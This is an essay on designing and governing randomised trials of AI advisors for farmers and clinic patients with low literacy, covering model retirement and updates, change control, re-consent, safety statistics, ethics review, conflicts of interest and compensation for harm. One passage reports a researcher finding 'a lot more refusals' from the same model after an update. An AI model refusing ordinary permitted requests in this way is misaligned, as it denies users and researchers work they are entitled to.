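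According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model. In early December 2026, the latest date until which it had tentatively committed to keep any model available was 9 November 2027. An average-length trial that began on 1 January 2027 would end about a month after that date. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose models they need for continuing studies. It explains elsewhere that it retires models because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in proportion to their number.

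Organisers should therefore check the model's retirement date before they enrol anyone, and ask the supplier in writing to keep that version running until the last follow-up. They could also run a model with downloadable weights on their own computers, where no supplier can withdraw it. But the small models that a charity can afford to run may be much worse in the participants' language, as they were in Hausa.

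A model can also change while its name stays the same. According to OpenAI's *Changelog*, the company pointed the name "chat-latest" at a new model on 24 November 2026 and plans to keep updating it. A team whose software requests "chat-latest" could get different answers the next day without changing its software. For *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who had run or were running studies of AI assistance. One interviewee had begun to see "a lot more refusals from the same exact model" and could no longer get the earlier version.

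Even careful researchers can leave the model version unclear. Agweyu and colleagues report that the Kenyan clinic trial used the May 2025 release of GPT-4o, but they began enrolling patients on 22 April. Either the model changed in the first weeks or the date is a mistake. This probably made little difference to patients, but readers can't tell which model advised the clinicians in April.

### A clear result or a better advisor

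Organisers can say exactly what they tested if they freeze the advisor, but if they update it during the trial, the result may not be accurate for any version that people used. For example, if the first version lowers harvests by 2%, the second raises them by 6%, and farmers get half their advice from each, the trial might show a gain of about 2%, which is wrong for both. Comparing early users with late ones won't reliably separate the versions' effects, because the weather may have changed too.

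Paskov and colleagues explain that the effect of an update on a trial depends largely on who gets it. If everyone in the AI arm moves to the new version at the same time, the comparison with the other arm can still be fair, although it then measures the effect of a changing service. If only some people move, the arm contains two treatments. This could easily happen where smartphone owners get a new version of an app while people with basic phones stay on the old one. If non-readers mostly have basic phones, they might then seem to gain less from AI because they were using an older model.

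However, freezing the model may keep people on a worse advisor. Suppose the frozen model answers 2% of questions dangerously, farmers will ask 5,000 more questions before harvest, and a new model would halve the rate. Freezing would lead to 50 extra dangerous answers for the sake of a result that is easier to interpret.

The new model may also introduce new faults. Suppose it cuts the rate of dangerous answers from 2% to 1% for the 4,000 questions in the main language but raises it from 2% to 7% for the 1,000 in a smaller dialect. The total then rises from 100 dangerous answers to 110. Speakers of the smaller dialect would bear all the added harm, and a test in the main language would show only an improvement.

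Freezing the model in Kano did not harm patients because the AI's advice never reached them. Where people act on the advice, researchers should freeze improvements to the model but still fix known dangers. For example, they should not leave a wrong pesticide dose in place until harvest to protect the trial's results.

| Approach | What the trial can show | What it means for participants | Where it fits |
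|---|---|---|---|
| One frozen version | The effect of one known advisor | They miss improvements but still get safety repairs | Shielded designs and trials of a few months |
| A few planned versions | The effect of the whole service and, less precisely, of each version | They wait for improvements until a planned date | Most trials that last more than one season |
| Free updating, with a group held back | The effect of a service that keeps changing | They get improvements soonest, and new faults too | Low-risk advice from a team that tests every change |

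People in the held-back group keep their existing services throughout the trial, so the organisers have a fair comparison. The organisers could instead keep some users on the original advisor to learn what effect the updates had, but only while experts doubt that the newer version is better.

Updating the model in a few planned versions will usually be the best compromise for a farm advisor. The team can change versions between seasons, when nobody is halfway through a course of spraying. Each version is then tested on less data, so its results are less precise. With three versions in use for equal periods, the margin of error for each is about √3, or 1.7, times as wide as for the whole trial.

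The Center for Global Development's playbook also advises organisers to label each version and agree releases with the engineers, so that an update doesn't spoil the comparison. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) recommends keeping the version fixed and checking whether changes during the study affected the result. It notes that SPIRIT-AI, a standard for clinical AI trial protocols, already requires a plan for model updates.

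Freezing the advisor does not control what the comparison group uses. CGD warns that people in that group may take up newer general-purpose AI on their own, so a trial can end up comparing an old farm advisor with a better chatbot. Staff should ask people in both arms which AI tools they have used. Some researchers interviewed by Paskov and colleagues suggest letting participants admit such use after the study without penalty.

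### A procedure for making changes

The team should sort every change by what it could affect, because even a small edit can do serious harm. In the Kenyan trial, the prompt contained the rules for red, yellow and green alerts, so rewording one sentence of those rules could have changed which alerts clinicians saw. Adding an instruction to "keep answers short" might lead the model to leave out the warning to wear gloves.

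| Change | Example | Before general use | Renewed consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Two caps" instead of "20 ml" | Rerun the safety set in every language | No |
| Knowledge source | A new pesticide list | Also write questions about every changed entry | Only if the risks change |
| Model | A new language model or speech recogniser | Also repeat the voice tests, inform the board and start with a few users | If the risks change or another company gets the recordings |
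| New function | Loan advice from a farm advisor | Repeat all the tests that the original advisor had to pass | Yes |

When staff rerun the safety set, they should compare the old and new answers to each question. If the old version gave six dangerous answers and the new one gives four, all four could still be on questions that the old version answered safely. People who had learned to trust the advisor on those questions would have no warning that its answers had become dangerous.

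A new model may also not support settings that the protocol specifies. The Kenyan team ran GPT-4o at a low "temperature", which makes a model's answers vary less. Anthropic removed that setting from the October 2026 version of its programming interface. A team with only 60 days' notice that its model will be retired could struggle to find such problems, fix them and retest in four languages. The team should therefore choose and test a backup model before the trial begins.

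After the tests, a few people in the AI arm should use the new version first, with a competent person checking any advice that could seriously hurt them. This small group can reveal only common faults. If 50 people ask four questions each and all 200 answers are safe, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be as high as 1.5%, by the rule of three. The group should include speakers of every language and some non-readers, but non-readers shouldn't always go first, since they are the least able to notice a mistake.

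The software should record the exact versions of the model, prompt, documents and speech software used for each answer. If an agronomist later finds a wrong dose, staff can trace everyone who got advice from the same version. Staff should also keep the previous version ready so that they can switch back within minutes, if the supplier still offers it.

Staff should tell the board about a new model or function before anyone uses it, and can give the board a list of smaller changes at each meeting. If staff block a topic in an emergency, they should tell the board the same day, and the repair still has to pass the tests before they unblock the topic. If the weekly language check shows that answers have changed even though the team changed nothing, staff should treat this as a change of model.

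### When to ask participants again

Participants need to consent again if a change would make the original explanation untrue in a way that could affect their decision to take part. A farmer who agreed to hear about pests has not agreed to advice on borrowing. She should also be asked again if a different company will hear her recordings, an agronomist will stop checking doses, or the trial will run for another season. Until she agrees, she should keep the old arrangement if it is still safe, and otherwise use the existing helpline. Neither silence nor pressing a key to get past a recorded message counts as agreement.

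Asking about every edit would be a mistake. People would tire of the questions and start saying yes without listening. The first consent conversation can explain that the team may improve the machine during the trial, which covers small corrections and a new model that brings no new risks. Even so, callers should hear about a new model, because they may have learned when to trust the old one:

> The machine on this line has changed since you last called. We have tested it, but it can still be wrong. If it gives you a different amount from before, do not spray. Stay on the line and a person will help you.

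When the organisers need consent again, the field worker can explain only what is new and ask one teach-back question about it. Nurses and farm advisers also need to know about the new model. They may have practised catching the old model's mistakes, so the organisers should repeat the test with planted errors.

### What earlier safety data can still show

After a major change to the model, the count of safe answers should restart from zero, because answers from the old version are weak evidence about the new one. Suppose the old model gave 3,000 safe answers and no dangerous ones, so the upper bound on its danger rate is 0.1%. The team then replaces it, and the new model gives 100 safe answers. Pooling all 3,100 answers would still give a bound of about 0.1%, but the new model's 100 answers alone give a bound of 3%.

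Evidence of harm from before a model update should still count after it. Otherwise, a team could avoid reaching a stopping limit by updating the model whenever the results looked bad. For example, suppose 300 farmers in each arm complete a season while the AI arm uses the old version, and 12 in the AI arm have a serious loss, compared with 6 in the other arm. After an update, another 300 farmers join each arm, and 11 and 6 of them have serious losses. The trial should then assess harm using the combined totals of 23 and 12.

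| | AI arm | Comparison arm | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 12 of 300 | 6 of 300 | 1.44 |
| New version | 11 of 300 | 6 of 300 | 1.23 |
| Both versions | 23 of 600 | 12 of 600 | 1.89 |

Neither version alone reaches the pause limit of 1.8, but the two together do. The board should look at all three rows. It can give the old losses less weight if the team has found their cause and shown that it is absent from the new version, but not just because the team says the new model is better.

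Staff should attribute each harm to the version of the model that gave the advice. If a farmer follows the old version's advice to spray in June and loses her crop in September, after the update, staff should record the loss under the old version.

### Ordinary software faults

A trial can also go wrong because of software that has nothing to do with the model. The configuration error that switched on AI Consult for some comparison clinicians in Kenya affected 45 patient visits, or 0.4% of those recruited. If a fraction *c* of the comparison arm gets the AI, the difference between the arms shrinks to roughly

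(1 − *c*) × the true difference.

With 45 patients exposed out of more than 4,600, a real benefit or harm would look only about 1% smaller, which hardly matters. If nobody had noticed until a fifth of the comparison patients had been exposed, it would have looked a fifth smaller, and the trial would have needed about 1.6 times as many patients (1/0.8²) to detect it. A nightly count of AI responses on the comparison clinicians' accounts would reveal this fault within a day, because the count should always be zero.

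The labelling error in Kano, which for 26 days always put the unassisted plan first, did more damage. People may judge the second of two plans more strictly or more kindly, whatever it contains. Sautmann, one of the Kano researchers, sets out an analysis that allows for this. In simplified form,

rating = patient's baseline + *b* × assisted + *c* × second,

where "assisted" and "second" are each 1 if the description fits the plan and 0 if it doesn't. The researchers wanted to know *b*, the effect of the AI. While the fault lasted, every assisted plan was also the second plan, so they could estimate only *b* + *c*.

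When Abaluck and colleagues discovered the error, they registered their decision to discard the ratings for those 169 patients, about a quarter of the total. This was the right response, but it probably left them with less evidence about the sickest patients, for whom a mistake matters most. Physicians rated 33% of all 660 patients as seriously ill but only 24% of the 491 who remained, which means that roughly 60% of the discarded group were rated seriously ill. Two of the eight physicians took part only in the early period and may have judged illness differently, which could explain some of the gap.

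An automatic check could have caught the fault much sooner. If the order is random, the unassisted plan has about a one in 1,000 chance (1/2¹⁰) of coming first ten times in a row. At six or seven patients a day, the software could have flagged such a run by the end of the second day.

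## Who approves the trial, who answers for harm and what participants are owed

The teams in Kano and Nairobi found faults in their own software and reported them. Participants can't rely on every team to do that, so people outside the team have to review a trial before it starts and be able to reject it.

### Who reviewed the Kenyan clinic trial

Agweyu and colleagues report that Amref Health Africa's ethics committee approved the randomised trial of AI Consult at Penda Health, and that Nairobi County, Kiambu County and the National Commission for Science, Technology and Innovation authorised it. The earlier rollout study, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, had to leave out Penda's one clinic in Kiambu because the researchers had sought approval only in Nairobi.

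Kenya's medical device regulator, the Pharmacy and Poisons Board, decided that AI Consult was outside its remit, so the researchers didn't need the special permission that some countries require to test an unapproved device on patients. The decision did not mean the software was safe, and it left the ethics committee as the main outside check on the risk to patients. Such committees mostly read protocols and consent forms, so they should also ask for the results of the tests on the model.

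The same model could tell a farmer how much pesticide to mix, or advise a trader to borrow. A medical device regulator would have even less reason to examine that advice, and a health charity's ethics committee might never hear of it. Review would then depend largely on who runs the trial. University economists usually submit such trials to an ethics board, but a company can call the same test product development. Other laws may apply without protecting the farmer or the trader from bad advice. Kenya's Data Protection Act, which the clinic trial followed, covers personal data, not farming advice. J-PAL's *EVAH Request for Proposals (RFP)* (2026), a set of answers for applicants to a research fund, mentions India because of its controls on foreign funding, which govern a charity's money.

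Before enrolling anyone, organisers should ask the authorities responsible for pesticides, lending and consumer protection which rules apply, and get the answers in writing. If every authority replies that the advisor is outside its remit, the organisers still need an independent committee. For a farm advisor, the committee should include an agronomist, someone who understands household debt, and at least one person who can't read.

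### What ethics committees miss

Even a trial with every approval can have serious ethical problems. *A Call for Structured Ethics Appendices in Social Science Papers* (Asiedu, Karlan and colleagues, 2021) points out that ethics boards exist to protect research participants and that they examine a narrow set of issues. Most boards don't consider risks to field staff, for example, because the staff aren't participants.

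A board in another country may also know too little about the village to foresee that a local leader's rivals will accuse him of using the project to stay in power, or that leaders will take bribes from villagers for something the project gives away. Local boards are better able to spot these dangers, but they can't watch every consent conversation. Some field workers treat consent as a formality and hurry through the text to get a thumbprint. Supervisors can catch the worst cases by checking the time stamps on electronic forms for explanations that lasted only a few seconds.

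Many AI researchers don't report any ethical review. For *Human Participants in AI Research*, McKee (2023) used a language model to identify papers from two large AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 that used new data collected from people. According to the abstract, fewer than one in four of these papers confirmed independent ethical review, informed consent or payment of participants, though the paper's table gives 25.8% for review, 17.5% for consent and 24.6% for payment. At one of the conferences, only 2.6% of the papers mentioned consent. Some teams probably obtained consent without reporting it, and habits may have improved since 2023. But an engineer from this field could easily start work on a farm trial without ever having written an ethics application.

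### Nine questions for a farming trial

Asiedu and colleagues propose that researchers think about nine questions before a project begins and answer them in an appendix to each paper. The questions work well as a planning tool for Abate's FarmerChat trial in Nakuru.

1. *Are experts uncertain which arm is better for participants, and whether a better policy is available?* If they aren't, researchers may still draw lots when the better option is scarce and nobody has a stronger claim to it. That argument is weak for software. Field staff are scarce, but the language model in the Penda trial cost only about four cents per patient. The Nakuru trial therefore has to rest on real doubt about whether the app helps.
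2. *Do the researchers control the programme?* If they fund it, direct it or employ the people who deliver it, they answer for its ethics. If the researchers' own staff help people in Nakuru to install the app, farmers will reasonably take it as an endorsement.
3. *Could the programme harm participants or anyone else?* A wrong dose could hurt the farmer, her labourers and her neighbours. The digital trade partnership eTrade for all adds that bad advice about pesticide can lead farmers to break the law.
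4. *Could the research itself do harm?* Interviewers have to travel to 600 villages, with the usual risk of road accidents. People in the villages without the app may feel unlucky or resentful.
5. *Do the researchers have a financial or reputational interest in the result?* Karlan once co-founded a company that sells commitment contracts. He has given up his shares, but he still counts his public association with the idea as a conflict. In Nakuru, the same would apply to anyone who worked on *Farmer.Chat* (2024), the developer's own paper, which reported benefits for women and farmers with low literacy.
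6. *Does any contract limit what the researchers may publish?* A sponsor must not be able to block the results. Asiedu and colleagues accept some milder limits, including secrecy about proprietary technology. For an AI advisor, that exception is too generous if it hides the prompt or the model version. Penda's researchers published their full prompt, although the model itself is proprietary.
7. *Will participants hear the results?* The Nakuru team should plan a spoken report for all 600 villages, including those that never had the app.
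8. *Could someone misuse the findings?* Asiedu and colleagues imagine a loan that raises incomes on average but hurts a vulnerable minority, and lenders who expand it anyway. In Kenya, a ministry could use an average gain in harvests to justify replacing human farm advisers, even for farmers who do worse with the app.
9. *Are there other ethical issues?* For an AI advisor, these include changes to the model and what farmers will use if the service closes.

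To answer the first question, researchers should compare the arms on every serious harm they can foresee, as well as on the outcomes the study is about. Asiedu and colleagues think those outcomes are usually enough, but a trial that measures harvests could then pass the test even if experts expected the advisor to poison more farmers.

The list also has a large gap, because none of its nine questions covers who will pay if the trial harms someone. Asiedu and colleagues deliberately left out any account of actual harms, partly because they feared that readers would take a lucky result as proof that a trial was ethical. That is a good reason to judge the design before the results are in, but not to leave compensation undecided.

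It's hard to tell how many economists have taken up the proposal. The published version, *A call for structured ethics appendices in social science papers*, has 36 citations in Scopus, but researchers can cite the idea without writing an appendix. The share of new field trials that include an ethics appendix would be a better measure. Evans (2021), in *Towards improved and more transparent ethics RCTs*, also suggests ways to report ethical decisions more openly.

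### Who gains from a good result

The two studies at Penda show why each conflict of interest needs its own safeguard. OpenAI paid for the rollout study and took part in the analysis and reporting. Of the 18 people who wrote the paper, ten worked for Penda, seven for OpenAI and one for Nairobi County, which had also approved the study.

The study also used two OpenAI models to rate clinicians' notes. The models' ratings showed that AI Consult had cut treatment errors by 22% and 19%, while the physicians' ratings showed a cut of 13%. The researchers sensibly used the physicians' figure as their main result. A team that relied on the vendor's models alone would have reported a much larger benefit.

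The Gates Foundation funded the later trial. OpenAI had no role in the trial's design, analysis or publication, but it gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool. Two of the researchers, Robert Korom and Sarah Kiptinness, held stock options in Penda. They had also led the rollout study, so they also had a reputational interest by Asiedu and colleagues' definition.

| Interest | Safeguard | What remains |
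|---|---|---|
| OpenAI funded and helped to analyse the rollout | Physicians rated notes without knowing who had the AI | OpenAI chose the physicians, and no outside team wrote the paper |
| OpenAI supported Penda before the trial | Penda had chosen the model before OpenAI offered support, and OpenAI had no say in the trial | Penda may hope for more support |
| Two researchers held options in Penda | Three statisticians without options ran the analysis, and outside physicians judged harm without knowing the trial arm | One of the two helped to extract the data |
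| The same two had reported good results before | The team published its protocol and analysis plan | They could still influence how the paper described the findings |
| A county employee co-wrote the rollout paper | Other bodies also had to approve the study | The county should let someone else decide |

It is a good sign that the team published the trial's main result even though it was not a clear success. But disclosure in a journal helps only people who read journals, so participants with low literacy should hear during the consent conversation who made the AI advisor and who will earn money if it does well.

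McKee warns that companies' confidentiality agreements may frighten participants into silence, even when the agreements allow them to report harm. Nobody should have to sign or thumbprint such an agreement to join a trial.

### A hospital bill and a failed harvest

When a trial harms a participant, she shouldn't have to bear the loss alone, because the organisers, their funders and future users all benefit from learning whether the advisor works. If she falls ill, the organisers should pay for her treatment. If she loses a crop, they should replace its value in time for her to buy seed for the next season. If she takes a bad loan, they should cover what it cost her.

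A hospital bill is the simplest case for compensation because it has a date and an amount, but its cause is harder to establish. The physicians who reviewed the 33 deaths and hospital admissions in the Penda trial attributed none of them to the AI, so a scheme that paid only for harm caused by the AI would have paid nobody. Such a scheme also gives organisers a financial reason to conclude that the AI did not cause the harm.

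Organisers could avoid both problems by paying for every emergency admission in both arms during follow-up. If each of the 27 admissions in the Penda trial had cost $300, the total would have been $8,100, or less than a dollar for each of the 9,691 participants. Free hospital care might tempt poor people to join a dangerous trial, but an ethics committee should prevent that by rejecting dangerous trials rather than by making participants pay for their own care.

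Nobody sends a farmer a bill for a failed harvest. Her loss is the difference between what she harvested and what she would have harvested without the advice, which no one can observe. The comparison villages provide an estimate. Suppose that her crop is usually worth $400, farmers in the comparison villages got 80% of their usual harvest because of a drought, and she got only $100. Her loss is about

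0.8 × $400 − $100 = $220.

If she bought the spray on credit, the organisers should add the interest. Someone outside the trial team should calculate the payment, so that field staff don't see interim results. The payment should arrive within weeks, because waiting until after the final analysis could make it too late for planting.

A participant who is harmed shouldn't have to prove who was at fault. The mistake could have come from the language model, the speech software, an outdated document or a field worker's instructions. *Ethical Considerations in Personal Health Large Language Models* (Liu and Liu, 2026) describes the same problem with health advisors. Because developers, deployers and health institutions share responsibility, it is hard to say who should answer for a harm, and users have little recourse.

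A fund that pays without proof of fault would be better. The farmer would need to show only that she got the advice and followed it, and that it could plausibly have caused her loss. Staff can confirm the advice from the call log, and an agronomist can examine the field. The fund should pay in doubtful cases, since a wrong refusal could cost her a year's income. The organisers and their suppliers can settle afterwards who reimburses the fund.

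A compensation fund sized for ordinary losses would be affordable, but it might be too small for the worst case. If 1,500 farmers use the advisor and one in 50 loses a $400 crop, the losses come to $12,000, or $8 per farmer. But the advisor can repeat a mistake. If it gives half the farmers the same wrong dose in one week, those 750 could lose $300,000 in total. If only 150 farmers start in the first season, the same fault would cost $30,000. The organisers should keep enrolment to a number whose losses they can cover, or buy insurance before they enrol more.

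Some losses are visible only in averages, like the 8% shortfall among weaker businesses in the Kenyan trial of an AI business adviser. The fund could pay the average loss to everyone in the affected group. For a shop that would have earned $100 a month, that would be $48 over six months. Some people would get more than they lost and others less, but without group payments none of them would get anything.

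### Complaints, results and the end of the service

Consent forms usually give a telephone number for the researchers. Asiedu and colleagues explain that participants may not call it because they have no phone or call credit, speak a different language, or feel that the researchers are too important to bother. A complaints line for people with low literacy should therefore be free, and someone who speaks the caller's language should answer it. If a caller says that her maize turned yellow after she sprayed it, the staff member should open a case even if she doesn't call it a complaint.

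She also needs a way to follow the case without paperwork. Staff can identify it by her name and a spoken code word, call her back within two days and explain the decision aloud. If she disagrees, someone who doesn't work for the organisers should review the decision. The AI advisor shouldn't handle complaints about its own advice. She should be able to complain without going through the village chief or the shopkeeper, since either may have helped bring the trial to the village.

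Participants should also hear what the trial found. Agweyu and colleagues presented their results at a workshop for Penda's managers, health ministry leaders and other local stakeholders, but they don't mention presenting them to patients. Asiedu and colleagues acknowledge that reporting back is expensive, that people move away, and that participants may act on complicated findings they have misunderstood. They suggest recorded audio or video as a cheaper method, and want researchers to ask people during the consent conversation whether they want the results.

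For a farm advisor, a village meeting and a two-minute recording would reach most people. The recording should explain what happened to harvests, whether any group did worse, and what to do now. "The machine gave good advice about planting but sometimes gave the wrong amount of spray" is more useful to a farmer than an average effect. The team should test the recording on a few listeners first, because someone who hears only that the machine "worked" may trust it too much.

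If the advisor helped, people who have come to depend on it have a strong claim to keep it. The cost of the model is often a poor excuse for taking the advisor away. At four cents a patient and about 1,000 visits a day, AI Consult's model would cost Penda roughly $15,000 a year, and in the trial, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with the AI. Staff, telephone lines and safety checks cost more than the model, so the organisers should agree before enrolment who will pay for them after the trial.

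If nobody will keep the service running after the trial, participants should know the closing date when they join. The service should close after harvest, with spoken reminders a month before and a week before. Calls should then go to an existing helpline. The complaints line and the compensation fund should stay open longer, because some losses appear late.

### What funders require, and whether these duties deter good trials

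Funders can insist on protections that no regulator requires. Wellcome, the Gates Foundation and the Novo Nordisk Foundation fund the Evidence for AI in Health initiative. J-PAL's *Request for Proposals* (2026) for the initiative offers up to $3 million for a trial of an AI tool that helps health workers make decisions. The project must have a leader based in sub-Saharan Africa, South Asia or South-East Asia, and at least 80% of the money must go to organisations there. The initiative does not fund tools that advise patients directly.

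J-PAL's *Evidence for AI in Health Initiative Application Guidelines* require applicants to have ethics approval before they sign a contract. The guidelines also include questions about risks to participants, staff and neighbours, contracts that would stop researchers from reporting the model's failures, and partners' incentives to promote the tool beyond what the evidence supports. These questions cover much of Asiedu and colleagues' list.

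Other conditions are looser. According to J-PAL, applicants choose which form of consent to use, subject to ethics approval and national law, and not every study needs an independent oversight committee. The organisation running the tool can also evaluate it if the conflict of interest is managed. The grant can pay for the model during the trial but not for commercial use afterwards. Wellcome promises that all findings will be free to read online, but this doesn't help patients who can't read. Neither the questions about risk nor the answers about ethics mention compensation, although each funder's own policy on clinical trials also applies.

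Critics could reasonably object that requiring compensation, complaints lines and continued access will stop useful trials. Small charities may be unable to afford insurance, which would leave only large companies able to run trials. Worse, a charity might release its advisor without a trial, and users would face the same mistakes without follow-up calls, a monitoring board or a compensation fund. Duties that apply only to research penalise organisations for testing whether their product works.

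If organisers refuse to compensate people, the cost of a failed harvest stays with a farmer who may have to sell her animals to pay it. In the earlier example, ordinary losses came to $12,000, or 0.4% of a $3 million grant. Organisers can also match the duties to the risk. A service that gives only planting dates needs a much smaller compensation fund than one that recommends pesticide.

But this doesn't solve the problem of organisations that release an advisor without a trial. Funders could solve it by attaching the same duties to any large release they pay for. The Gates Foundation is well placed to start because it also paid to develop farm advisors in Kenya and Bihar aimed at people with low literacy (Gates Foundation, GIZ and CLEAR Global, *Disrupting agricultural advisory utilizing generative AI*, 2025). If it required a compensation fund for each advisor's release as well as its trial,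 a developer could no longer save money by skipping the trial.
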